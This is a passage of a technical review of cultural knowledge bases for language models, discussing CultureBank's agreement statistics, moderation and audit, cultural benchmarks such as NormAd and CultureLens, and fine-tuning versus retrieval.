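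The statement that Australians don't tip would be right in most cafés, but relying on it in an expensive restaurant could be embarrassing. If the statement comes with an agreement level of 0.5, a model or a person checking its answers can at least see that the matter isn't settled. Each descriptor also comes with its support, the number of statements merged into it.

Separate fields also make CultureBank easier for others to filter and reuse than loose sentences would be. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a chatbot called ChatBlackGPT. It filtered CultureBank for entries on the Black and African diaspora and asked both systems the 271 questions attached to them. Any mistakes in the entries are also carried over into work that reuses them.

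### How much a small sample can support

Shi and colleagues calculate the agreement level by averaging the zeros and ones in a cluster and rounding to one decimal place. An average from five statements can take only six values, and a single comment moves it by 0.2. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval. The Wilson interval is a version that works tolerably well for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. With a share *p* among *n* statements, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

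(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Statements that agree | Agreement level | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.8 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

With five statements, a level of 0.8 means that the share of people who agree could be anywhere from 38% to nearly 100%. Even at a level of 1.0, more than 40% of people could disagree. With fifty statements, a level of 0.8 does mean that a clear majority agrees.

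Most of CultureBank is closer to the top of the table. In the part of the TikTok data that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing models, 924 of 1,169 descriptors (79%) had a support of 20 or less, and only 70 had more than 50. The records give support in steps of ten, so anyone calculating an interval has to guess the exact number. Publishing the two counts, for example "4 of 5", would be simpler and more informative than a rounded average.

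### Why comments under one video count for less

These intervals assume that the statements are independent, like answers from people a pollster calls at random. TikTok comments are not independent, because people who comment on a video have all just watched it, and many have read the other comments. If the video's creator says that nobody tips in Japan, viewers who agree may add a quick "so true", while those who know of an exception may not comment.

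The extraction step adds to this problem. Because the model received the video's description along with each comment, it could take a statement's content from the video when the viewer had only agreed with it. Ten replies like "same here" might become ten separate statements about tipping, all with content from one person. The prompt also told the model to split a comment containing several pieces of cultural knowledge into several records, so one commenter could count more than once.

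Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in bunches. If each video contributes *m* statements, and ρ is the correlation between statements under the same video, then *n* statements are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that fifty statements come from ten videos, five from each, and that ρ is 0.3. They are then worth about 23, and the interval for 40 out of 50 widens from 0.67–0.89 to about 0.60–0.91. If all fifty came from a single video, they would be worth about three. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation in CultureBank, but the number of videos behind a descriptor clearly matters as much as the number of comments.

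Collections from the wider web have a similar problem. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a resource for auditing large collections of web text by language and region, found that in 34% of the locales with enough text to analyse by topic, more than half of the documents came from a single web domain. In 83 locales, all the documents came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

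The builder of a cultural knowledge base can easily make the same count if they keep the video and account identifiers until the clusters are complete. They could then report how many videos and people each descriptor is based on. A minimum of five different videos would be a much stronger safeguard than a minimum of five statements, but it would shrink the collection.

### Agreeing that people do something and approving of it

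It is unclear what the agreement level measures, and a larger sample would not settle this. In the preprint, Shi and colleagues define it as the percentage of people who agree. In the published version, they define it more carefully as the "% of commenters in the cluster who agree". According to an appendix, the model should output 1 if a comment agrees with the extracted information. But the field in the model's prompt is named "norm", and its values are "1 = norm; 0 = taboo".

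These definitions often give the same answer, but they can also come apart:

- A waiter in a tourist district writes that customers do leave tips and that he hates it. He affirms the practice and disapproves of it.
- A traveller reports leaving a tip that the owner returned. The story confirms that visitors tip and suggests that locals object.
- A local writes that nobody tips, but nobody would mind either. The practice is neither a norm nor a taboo, and the scale has no value for that.

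Mixed scoring of this kind could explain some unexpected values. Suppose ten Australians all write that people there don't tip. The model might record five of the comments as "do not tip" with a 1, because not tipping is the norm, and the other five as "tip" with a 0, because tipping is not. If these statements land in one cluster, the average is 0.5 even though all ten people said the same thing. The level in CultureBank's descriptor for Australia is also 0.5. The mention of high-end establishments suggests some real disagreement, but the number alone is not enough to rule out a scoring problem.

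The South African entry on frustration over working out prices and taxes is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues present its agreement level of 0.1 as a case of varied opinion. However, prices in South African shops normally include tax. The comments may have come from South Africans complaining about shops in the United States, which add tax at the till. In that case the model may have given zeros because working out the tax is not normal in South Africa, and the entry would score 0.1 even though almost everyone was frustrated. Only the original comments could show which reading is right.

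A builder can avoid this by asking for three separate judgements: whether the commenter reports that people follow the practice, whether the commenter reports that others approve of it, and whether the commenter approves of it. Each needs a "not stated" option. Separate judgements slow extraction and leave some answers blank, but a travel adviser needs to know whether a practice is rare or offensive, and a single average can't distinguish the two.

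### Moderation and the quality audit

The last step removes harmful content and personal details. Shi and colleagues used Perspective API, an automated tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, insults, threats and similar problems, and flagged anything above 0.2. They also used their own classifier and a list of keywords, then reviewed the flagged descriptors by hand. This reduced the TikTok collection from about 13,000 descriptors to 12,000.

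The keywords include "alcohol", "legal", "shame" and "safety" as well as slurs and drugs. Human review was important because these words also occur in useful advice, for instance about where drinking in public is a crime. The reviewers' instructions had a wider effect than the keywords, because reviewers were told to remove very personal experiences and "very subjective opinions", such as negative sentiments. Abuse clearly should be deleted from a collection that will feed chatbots, but a rule against negative opinions also removes people's complaints about their own culture, such as those of a daughter-in-law who resents cooking every holiday meal. The collection is therefore likely to make groups look more contented with their customs than they are.

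Four researchers checked a random sample of 200 TikTok descriptors, fifty each. They found 98.5% well formatted, 93.3% traceable and 84.5% meaningful. They applied the criteria consistently, with a kappa of 0.8 on a separate set of fifty descriptors that all four judged.

A descriptor counted as "meaningful" if it offered some specific insight. Shi and colleagues contrast the generic statement that Americans experience culture shock when they travel with the more useful one that they notice different units of measurement. If the sample is representative, about 1,800 of the TikTok descriptors are generic. These are more unhelpful than harmful, since they add little information when a model retrieves them.

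Traceability is a weaker test than it may sound, because it required only sufficient related information online. Shi and colleagues explain that they did not try to measure truth because the descriptors come from people's own reports and the researchers often did not belong to the group concerned. They could not establish remotely what families do in northern Argentina, for example. The descriptor about customers trying to tip in Japan would pass this test, because travel sites are full of advice on the subject. Each part of that descriptor has some basis, but the parts are combined wrongly.

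The 93.3% therefore shows that the software seldom invented customs, which was a reasonable worry with models of that generation. It is weak evidence of how many descriptors a member of the group would accept as written. To find out, a builder would have to show each descriptor to several members and ask whether it is correct, whether it is out of date and whom it leaves out. Checking even fifty descriptors for each of a few groups would give an error rate that the present audit can't provide.

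### Moving the pipeline to Reddit

Shi and colleagues repeated the process on Reddit and concluded that it can "be easily generalized to a different platform". They kept the clustering, summary, agreement and moderation steps but changed the two that process raw comments. The TikTok relevance filter worked badly because Reddit comments are much longer, so they trained a new one on 1,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. To get better results, they also replaced the extractor with a version of Mixtral they had trained on another 1,000 examples from GPT-4.

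The transfer to Reddit was easy in that it took only two thousand machine-made labels and the audit figures were nearly the same as before: 95.5% well formatted, 94.0% traceable and 85.0% meaningful. But the team had to notice that the filter was failing, and running the TikTok version unchanged on Reddit would still have produced thousands of tidy records. Because the audit used the same criteria as before, it again did not establish whether the descriptors were true.

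The change of method also gave GPT-4 more influence. For TikTok, three student researchers had labelled the comments used to train the filter for cultural content. For Reddit, GPT-4 supplied those labels and the example extractions, and it had already written the examples for the summariser. If it labels remarks about kimonos as cultural more readily than remarks about parking, the whole collection will lean towards topics like kimonos. *CultureForest* (2026), a newer test set on cultural norms in 53 countries and regions, was built using language models with human checks. It acknowledges a similar risk that the results may still reflect quirks of the models or prompts.

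Extracting descriptors from comments in another language, such as those on Korean forums or Brazilian videos, would be a harder test because languages differ in how they handle irony, politeness and unstated subjects. A Japanese comment can describe leaving a tip without stating who left it, so the extractor would have to guess the actor. Before trusting such a version, a builder should have speakers of the language label a few hundred comments and compare their labels with the extractor's output field by field, especially for who does what and whether the comment affirms or denies it.

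## Testing whether a model uses cultural knowledge in context

The builders of a cultural knowledge base can turn its records into test questions for a language model. Shi and colleagues did this in two ways with the 1,169 TikTok descriptors they had set aside for testing. CultureBank's entry on parents in Iceland leaving babies outside to nap in the cold shows how the two tests differ.

### The direct test and the grounded test

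The direct test asks a model outright whether most members of a group share a behaviour.

1. A rule turns the agreement level into a label: "yes" if it is above 0.5, otherwise "no".
2. The model receives the rest of the record. For Iceland this includes the group, the cold outdoor setting, the parents, the nap and its purpose.
3. The prompt asks whether the majority of the group would agree with the behaviour. The model has to pick yes or no, even if it is uncertain.
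4. The tester compares the answers with the labels.

The Icelandic entry describes the custom as widely accepted, so the expected answer is "yes". Because the labels are very unbalanced, Shi and colleagues report macro F1 instead of accuracy. F1 for "yes" combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If 80% of the labels were "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of 44.

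The grounded test asks for advice in a realistic situation and checks whether the answer uses the descriptor.

1. A language model reads the descriptor and invents a scenario, a client and a question. For Iceland, the client comes from a warm country and has just started a job in Reykjavik. Colleagues plan to bring small children to an outdoor team event, and the newcomer worries about them playing or napping in the cold.
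2. GPT-4 checks that the question is relevant to the descriptor and refers to it only indirectly. If not, the first model revises it.
3. The model under test sees the question, without the descriptor, and writes an answer.
4. GPT-4 judges whether the answer entails the descriptor, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the score.

An answer explaining that Icelandic parents often let babies sleep outdoors would score well here, while advice about warm layers and shelter would score badly. Human annotators found that 86% of the questions were grounded in their descriptors. Keeping the questions indirect was harder, and the Icelandic question mentions napping in the cold even though the instructions forbid any mention of the behaviour.

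### Why GPT-4 lost one test and won the other

The table gives the 2024 scores of models that had no extra training on CultureBank. The models are all old now, so their scores are mainly useful for understanding the tests.

| Model | Direct test (macro F1) | Grounded test (entailment score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.4 | 62.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 44.6 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.6 | 64.5 |
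| Mixtral-8x7B | 41.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer and stronger GPT-4 on the direct test but lower on the grounded one. Shi and colleagues read the answers and found that many habits had no clear threshold for being common, and that GPT-4 was more conservative in ambiguous cases. A yes/no label can't show that only some people have a habit, so cautious answers lose points. In a small cluster, a single comment can also change the label from "no" to "yes".

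The rule can penalise a correct answer. CultureBank's Australian entry describes tipping as not common or expected and has an agreement level of 0.5, so its label would be "no". A model would get no credit for answering that most Australians would agree with the description. GPT-3.5's lead therefore shows mainly that its guesses matched the labels more often, and is poor evidence that it knew more about the groups.

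GPT-4's win on the grounded test isn't strong evidence either, because the gap is 3.5 points and GPT-4 both judged the answers and wrote the examples that the question-writing model learned from. The small Llama-2-7B practically tied with GPT-3.5 on this test, though it trailed by 31 points on the other. The answers are more informative than the scores. Shi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could give a good deal of information about many cultures when asked directly, but sometimes gave the same template advice to users in quite different cultural settings.

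### When the record is also the answer key

A high score on the grounded test means an answer matches CultureBank, whether or not CultureBank is right. For example, a model that tells a tourist not to tip in Japan may lose points for leaving out the garbled part of CultureBank's descriptor.

The same problem makes scores for rarer customs hard to interpret. GPT-4 scored 75.8 on descriptors with more than 50 supporting statements and 65.0 on those with 20 or fewer. Shi and colleagues had expected models to do worse on less common customs. But records based on a handful of comments are also more likely to be wrong, and a model that gives the correct answer loses points when the record is wrong.

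A correct record may still not fit the person asking. The newcomer in Reykjavik is not a parent, and perhaps the best advice is to leave the decision to the colleagues and tell them about any particular danger at the site. That answer doesn't have to mention outdoor naps, so it could score close to zero. An answer that explained the custom and then told the newcomer to put the babies outside would entail the descriptor perfectly.

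### NormAd: the same story with more or less information

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could apply a norm to a particular act. It took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on community interviews (unrelated to Fung and colleagues' CultureAtlas). GPT-4 turned these norms into 2,633 short stories that do not name a country. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested must say whether this was acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral.

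Each story comes with one of three kinds of context. The model may get only the country, Egypt. It may also get a value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. Or it may get the rule itself, that leaving a little food signifies abundance and shows appreciation. The expected answer is "no" in all three cases.

The best models of 2024 judged 51–56% of the stories correctly when given only the country, and 59–63% when also given the value. When the prompt included the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6%, compared with 95.6% for two graduate students. People given only a country and a value scored 91.6%, but they were students from India, China and South Korea who each judged 12 stories about their own country, while the models judged stories about all 75 countries.

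Some of the low scores may be due to the "neutral" label, which marks stories that neither follow nor break a given norm. In a Mexican example, Alex offers a newcomer some lunch, and the norm is about complimenting food. Most people would call Alex's behaviour acceptable, but the expected answer is "neutral". The best models averaged only 42% on neutral stories, even when they were given the norm.

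Many of the stories are easy for newer models. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a broader test of models' cognitive abilities, reuses NormAd with only the country as context and drops every story that three baseline models all judged correctly. This makes the test harder, but it also raises the share of stories with doubtful labels, since models are more likely to be marked wrong on those. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they treat culture as static and that their source records only the dominant view in each country.

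### What happens when the stated norm is wrong

A model can do well on NormAd's easiest setting by accepting whatever rule the prompt contains. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by also giving models norms that contradict the documented ones. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios for 75 countries, again based on the Cultural Atlas. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors, and the question is how to give feedback. The documented norm is that people avoid direct criticism, and the contradictory norm is that they generally criticise directly.

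The researchers tested three open models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, under eight combinations of country, value and norm. The models either chose between two options or wrote open-ended advice. Two other language models then judged whether the advice matched the documented norm, without seeing what the prompt contained. The table gives the percentage of open-ended answers judged to match the norm.

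| Added to the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Documented norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and documented norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Contradictory norm | 28.4 | 25.7 | 44.6 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.9 | 17.1 | 44.0 |

Including the word "Thailand" made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept a false claim about Thais, but made almost no difference to Qwen. Naming the country seems to make any norm more believable. When the country wasn't named, models often rejected true norms that differed from their defaults, which were close to those of English-speaking countries. Naming it led them to accept most of these norms, but also more false ones. When given only the country, Llama answered that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite, but when given the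 opposite norm, it presented declining as impolite.

How the norm was presented mattered even more. When the prompt attributed the contradictory norm to a guide to local customs, only 5–7.5% of answers still matched the documented norm. When the user expressed some doubt, the figures rose to 43.2% for Llama, 59.5% for Gemma and 91.0% for Qwen. This is a serious problem for cultural knowledge bases, because a retrieved descriptor also looks like information from a source.

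Multiple-choice tests understate the difficulty. Given only the country, the models picked the right option in 75.6–87.3% of cases, well above their results on open-ended advice.

### Where the knowledge goes

Arif and colleagues also tested whether a contradictory norm in the prompt erases a model's knowledge about a country or only overrides it. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. The researchers blocked attention to the contradictory norm while the model generated its answer. The share of answers matching the documented norm rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma. These results are almost the same as when the prompt contains no norm.

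Most of the effect came from a narrow band of layers about a third to halfway through each model. Blocking the norm in four of Llama's 32 layers recovered 73% of the improvement, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 recovered 86%. The models processed true norms at the same depth, so there is no sign of a separate route for claims that conflict with what they learned in training.

The models retain their cultural knowledge after being given a contradictory norm. In scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, it followed the documented norm only 25.5% of the time when also given the contradictory one. Blocking the contradictory norm raised this to 88.9%. In scenarios it had answered incorrectly from the country alone, blocking raised the figure only from 7.3% to 13.9%. Gemma showed the same pattern. Qwen's design ruled out this method, but erasing the contradictory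 norm from its internal state had a similar effect.

A simple classifier could also use a model's internal state, before the model began its answer, to predict whether the model would resist. Given one scenario where the model resisted and one where it gave in, the classifier ranked them correctly about 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen. The internal signal of a conflict between the norm and the country was weak in Llama and Gemma and clearer in Qwen, which resisted most.

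These results come from fairly small models and English prompts, and larger models may resist more. Resisting is also not always right. The benchmark counts a model as wrong if it accepts that an Indonesian host opens a present straight away, but some Indonesian families may well do so, and a user may be describing one of them. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

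### What a country field cannot encode

The tests so far change the country, the value or the norm, but many judgements depend on the occasion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) notes that laughing is fine at a party but inappropriate at a funeral.

The "foreign speaker" English of Asian American students, which Zhou and colleagues take from Elaine Chun's study, is a harder case. It can be a courtesy to immigrant parents but mockery between classmates, even though the country, the ethnic group, the style and possibly the speaker are the same.

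CultureBank's field for the relation between actor and recipient could separate these two uses if someone recorded both. Even then, the field would not cover a student who repeats to a friend what she said to her mother. Chun found that when speakers quote in this style, one utterance can be both accommodation and mockery, depending on how people interpret the exchange. A tester could give a model the same sentence addressed to different listeners and ask how it would come across. A model that relied on the group label would give the same answer each time.

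*Whose Norms?* (2026) describes a test that varies what the people involved want while keeping the scenario and the local norm fixed. In one version, the person acting would rather ignore the norm and the other person favours it. In the second, their preferences are reversed, and in the third, both would rather ignore it. The third is especially useful because a model that still applies the norm is giving it more weight than the preferences of the only two people affected.

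### Tests that use conversation

Under CultureBank's instructions, grounded questions should name the cultural group. The Icelandic question does not, but it mentions Reykjavik. Real users often don't say where they come from, so the model has to infer it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests this situation with units of measurement, which have a definite right answer. In each of 3,672 conversations, a user from one of ten countries hints at their country, for example by naming a French shop, and then asks a question about a picture, such as what temperature it shows.

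With one hint, the best model in each family named the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two hints it was almost always right. The models were much less reliable at using the correct unit. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap, especially in larger models. So the models could identify both the user's country and the unit used there, but often didn't connect the two without prompting.

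*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) varies the preferences of users within the same culture. It has 60 simulated users from six cultures, some of whom follow a given norm, such as deferring to elders, while others avoid it. Each user's earlier conversations reveal these preferences, and the user then asks a real health question from an online forum. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 adapted correctly to 51.7% of the norms that users avoided but only 6.5% of those they followed.

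GPT-5.2 already scored 47.3% on the first measure without seeing any earlier conversation, so most of its apparent adaptation to avoid stereotyping people was its usual advice. The low figure for norms that users follow is harder to interpret, because the scoring checklist has an item for every norm a user follows or avoids, and even a considerate doctor would not address all of them in one reply. GPT-5.2 also wrote and marked the checklists, and its marks agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time.

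*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a simulated user from one of 58 groups in East and Southeast Asia reveals the situation over several turns. The assistant is not told the relevant taboos. For example, a Malaysian Chinese father asks what a hotel should confirm in writing for a wedding tea ceremony. He mentions incense and an altar only in his third message, and these make fire safety part of the problem.

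Across 14,610 conversations per model, 18 models avoided all the hidden taboos and safety traps 81.2% of the time on average (range 68.4% to 91.0%). GPT-5 mini gave the best help overall, but it also simulated the user and scored the answers. Tan and colleagues found that its scores were within one point of those of 42 human annotators on a five-point scale 90.1% of the time, a slightly higher rate of agreement than among the annotators themselves. This supports the ranking, but the hidden taboos still come from a fixed list of 962 entries, some of them taken from NormAd, so an outdated entry would lead to wrong scores here too.

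### Six faults in cultural benchmarks

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe many of these problems in their critique of 20 cultural benchmarks. They identify six faults and mark which benchmarks have each one. The counts in the second column are based on their checklist, which has 21 entries rather than 20.

| Fault | Tests marked | Remedies proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources that favour Western, urban internet users | 20 | Involve communities and social scientists from the start |
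| Countries treated as cultures | 6 | Make nationality one layer among several, such as local and migrant ties |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | Let annotators explain their choices, express doubt and dissent |
| Moral judgement reduced to survey answers | 7 | Ask for open-ended explanations as well as ratings |
| Consensus assumed | 6 | Record disputes and allow several correct answers |
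| Context missing | 4 | Add tone, history and power relations, and observe behaviour in simulations |

The counts are only a rough guide. NormAd has no mark for treating countries as cultures, although its stories are sorted by country. Two tests that the text criticises for lacking context also have no mark for it in the checklist. But the faults are easy to recognise, even in a test outside the 20. CultureBank's direct test, for example, assumes a consensus when it turns an agreement level of 0.6 into a plain "yes".

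Allowing several correct answers makes a test harder to score, and results from open-ended interviews are harder to compare across 75 countries. For anyone building a chatbot for a particular purpose, a small test that covers a few groups properly is probably more useful than a large one with a single answer for each country.

### A procedure for testing sensitivity to context

To test whether a model responds to more than the group label, a small team can keep the group fixed and change one feature of the situation at a time.

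1. Write a base question. For instance, an Icelandic mother asks whether she can leave her sleeping baby in a pram outside a Reykjavik café on a calm day just below freezing.
2. Make copies that each contain one change that should affect the advice: a storm warning, a baby with a fever, or a café in Chicago. The mother is Icelandic in all of them.
3. Make other copies with changes that should not matter, such as the name of the café or the mother's job.
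4. Before running the test, ask several members of the group which changes matter and why. Where they disagree, accept more than one answer.
5. Ask for free advice and run every version several times, since answers vary by chance. Then repeat the test with the changed feature mentioned a few turns before the question.
6. Calculate *s*, the share of relevant changes after which the advice changed in the right way, and *t*, the share of irrelevant changes after which it stayed the same. Report both, along with their harmonic mean, 2*st*/(*s* + *t*). A model that always gives the same advice has a *t* of 100% and an *s* of 0, so its combined score is 0, whereas a simple average would give it 50%.

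## Supplying descriptors by fine-tuning or retrieval

A developer who finds gaps in a model's cultural knowledge can try to fill them by fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, in this case on descriptors, so that their content becomes part of the model. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. Software searches a collection or the web for text relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Someone planning a trip to Japan could get the same advice about tipping either way, but mistakes are easier to correct with retrieval. A developer can delete a bad record from a collection in seconds, whereas a model trained on that record may keep repeating it until someone retrains the model.

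### CultureBank's two phases of training

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on CultureBank's TikTok descriptors, the small Llama-2-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The training had two phases.

1. The model trained on 9,402 descriptors, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short paragraphs. It went through the whole set eight times.
2. The team picked 2,000 realistic requests for advice that the untuned model had answered badly. They generated better answers by putting the relevant descriptor in the prompt, and trained the model on those answers for another eight rounds.

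They tried two methods in the second phase. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one.

The prompt for the better answers told the model to use the descriptor without stating its source. Fine-tuning therefore trained the model to present claims based on a handful of TikTok comments as its own knowledge. With retrieval, a developer can at least show users the record, its agreement level and its support.

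### How large the gains were

The table gives the results for Mixtral. The grounded test checks whether a model's advice reflects the relevant descriptor. CultureNLI tests how well a model predicts whether American or Indian annotators judge that one sentence follows from another. GlobalOpinionQA compares the model's answers to survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who choose each answer.

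| Test | Untuned | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded test, all 1,169 questions | 66.9 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| Grounded test, 70 best-supported descriptors | 73.9 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| CultureNLI, United States | 59.9 | 61.5 | 56.3 |
| CultureNLI, India | 60.8 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, similarity | 79.5 | 81.8 | 80.5 |

On the grounded test, tuning added 0.6 or 1.8 points. These scores come without margins of error. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 35 points, an average over 1,169 questions has a standard error of about one point, and the difference between two versions of a model has a similar one. A gain of 0.6 points would then be indistinguishable from noise, and 1.8 points would be borderline. The test also rewards what the model practised in the second phase. Since the test's descriptors were not in the training set, the model probably learned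 a habit of mentioning specific customs more than the customs themselves.

The CultureNLI results are mixed. The SFT version gained 1.6 points for the United States and 0.5 for India, while the DPO version, which did better on the grounded test, lost 3.6 and 5.4. Shi and colleagues write that the tuned models beat the untuned ones on both outside tests, but the DPO version did worse on this one. Tuning barely changed Llama-2-7B's score of about 39. GPT-4 scored 80.0 on the American questions without this training, so switching to a stronger model helped far more than tuning.

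In a blind comparison, human judges preferred the DPO version to untuned Mixtral 36% of the time, preferred the untuned model 15% of the time, and rated the two equal 49% of the time. With 50 comparisons, that is about 18 wins and seven or eight losses for the DPO version, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The judges found the choice hard, partly because they didn't belong to the groups in question.

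They may also have rewarded answers for sounding specific. In one example, a health-conscious backpacker asks how to enjoy European dairy products safely. GPT-4 gave ten general tips, including checking that products are pasteurised. The tuned model sounded better informed because it suggested artisanal cheese shops in France and named Parmigiano Reggiano. But it also listed Parma ham, which isn't dairy, and claimed that ageing raw-milk cheese ensures that no harmful bacteria survive. Ageing doesn't reliably kill them, so a pregnant traveller would be safer following GPT-4's tips.

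### Stored records compared with web search

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared retrieval from a stored collection with retrieval from the web. They built the stored collection by merging four others, for a total of about 468,000 entries. CultureAtlas supplied 239,376 summaries of Wikipedia articles, and Cube supplied 198,896 names of dishes, landmarks and art forms. CultureBank supplied 22,990 descriptors, and SeeGULL supplied 6,871 stereotypes, which were labelled as stereotypes.

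For each question, software fetched the five entries whose embeddings were closest to the question's. In the "selective" settings, the model then checked each entry and dropped those it classified as irrelevant. The researchers tested three small models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the open model OLMo 2 7B. They could add web search only to Gemini, so the comparison with search covers only that model.

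The main test was BLEnD, with about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries. Gemini did best with search. GPT-4o mini did best with stored entries, scoring slightly higher than Gemini did with search. OLMo did about as well without retrieval as with its best stored setting. Across the three models, the best stored setting reached 80.5%, which was not a significant improvement over no retrieval (p = .09).

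On NormAd's etiquette stories, Gemini again did best with search. Stored entries improved the average score across models when the model had checked their relevance. However, GPT-4o mini did best without search or stored entries when the prompt named a value as well as a country.

Web search helped most clearly on questions about Ethiopia. Gemini answered 60.3% of them correctly unaided, 62.9% with the best stored setting and 74.2% with web search. One question was about Ethiopia's most popular sports team, and the options were "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid". Gemini chose Real Madrid when unaided. The expected answer is "coffee", short for Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club, which a web search easily finds.

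The model also answered correctly in some of the stored settings, although none of the retrieved entries mentioned the club. In one case, the only text retrieved was a general entry on sport in Ethiopia, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest steered the model away from teams from other countries. So a correct answer after retrieval doesn't prove that the retrieved text contained it.

This is a weak test of CultureBank in particular, which made up only 5% of the merged collection. Cube made up 42%, but only one of its eight countries, the United States, is among BLEnD's ten. A few thousand good entries on Ethiopia might have led to a very different result.

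### The right country and the wrong situation

Even a large collection doesn't help if the software retrieves the wrong entry. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that retrieved texts often matched only part of a question, such as the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse.

The method makes this likely because an embedding represents a passage as a whole, not each part of it. Suppose someone asks whether to greet each guest individually at a friend's party in Egypt. An entry on Egyptian table manners shares the country and social setting, so it may rank above the one entry about greetings. If the collection has nothing on greetings, the software still returns the five nearest entries. Having the model check relevance helped only to a limited extent.

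An entry can also mislead when it matches the question's country and topic. One BLEnD question asks for the most popular fruit in the UK and offers apple, durian, mango and orange. A CultureBank entry on fruit in the UK describes "a particular preference for tropical varieties" and calls this normative. If the software retrieves that entry, the text points the model toward mango. Models tend to rely on text that looks like a reference, as Arif and colleagues showed with norms attributed to a guide to local customs.

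CultureBank's separate fields could help here, but this study stored only the paragraph that summarises each descriptor. A builder could filter entries by group label, then rank the rest by situation and return nothing if none matches closely. The filter could not be too strict, because some entries, such as the one on Americans in France, are labelled with the visitors' group.

### Knowing facts and sounding local

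Web search did worse on a test of stereotyping. Each of about 4,600 questions describes a person with one trait, such as "a fighter", and asks for the person's nationality. The options are four nationalities and a question mark for "unsure", which is the only correct answer. Without search, Gemini did best of the three models, but with search it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often. Web pages may make a stereotype look like a fact. A search tool may also make a model more likely to name a nationality, regardless of what it has learned about the trait.

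Stored entries had no such overall drawback. Across the three models, one setting with stored entries avoided stereotypes significantly better than no retrieval. The SeeGULL entries may explain this, since each begins with "One stereotype of", a label that indicates how the model should treat the claim. Web pages seldom have such labels.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked people whether retrieval made Gemini's writing more culturally informed. Gemini wrote stories for 100 prompts, ten for each of ten countries, and nine people from each country rated them from 0 to 4. The method made no significant difference (p = .827), and no country's raters showed a clear preference either. With 90 raters who each judged 30 stories, the study would almost certainly have detected even a fairly small effect. However, Gemini with search sometimes summarised a topic instead of writing a story,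 which lowered its ratings.

Three of the stories are about a shared meal in Mexico, and they help to explain the result. Retrieval changed details such as the food but left the story much the same. The unaided version has mole poblano and tequila, the one with stored entries has carne asada and a guessing game, and the one with search has pozole and enchiladas verdes. All three have a grandmother, a Miguel and a teenage Sofia, and in all three the sun sets on a family full of love and laughter.

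The researchers conclude that factual knowledge of a culture is different from cultural fluency, the ability to write or speak like someone with first-hand experience of it. Multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, and retrieval can improve it. Fluency is closer to the view of culture as something people do, and a list of dishes adds little to it. A traveller asking about tipping mainly needs facts, while someone who wants help with a condolence letter to a colleague in Addis Ababa needs fluency as well.

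### Chains of linked practices

One response to this problem is to store sequences of actions instead of single facts. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* describes one such collection, the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. Its builders prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o for if-then links on 65 subjects, such as wedding gifts and breakfast, in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. Each link connects an action to another that must come before it, follows from it, or is someone else's response to it. The model then filled in the steps between actions and continued the chains. The English version has 37,363 links, and the local-language versions have 16,709 in total.

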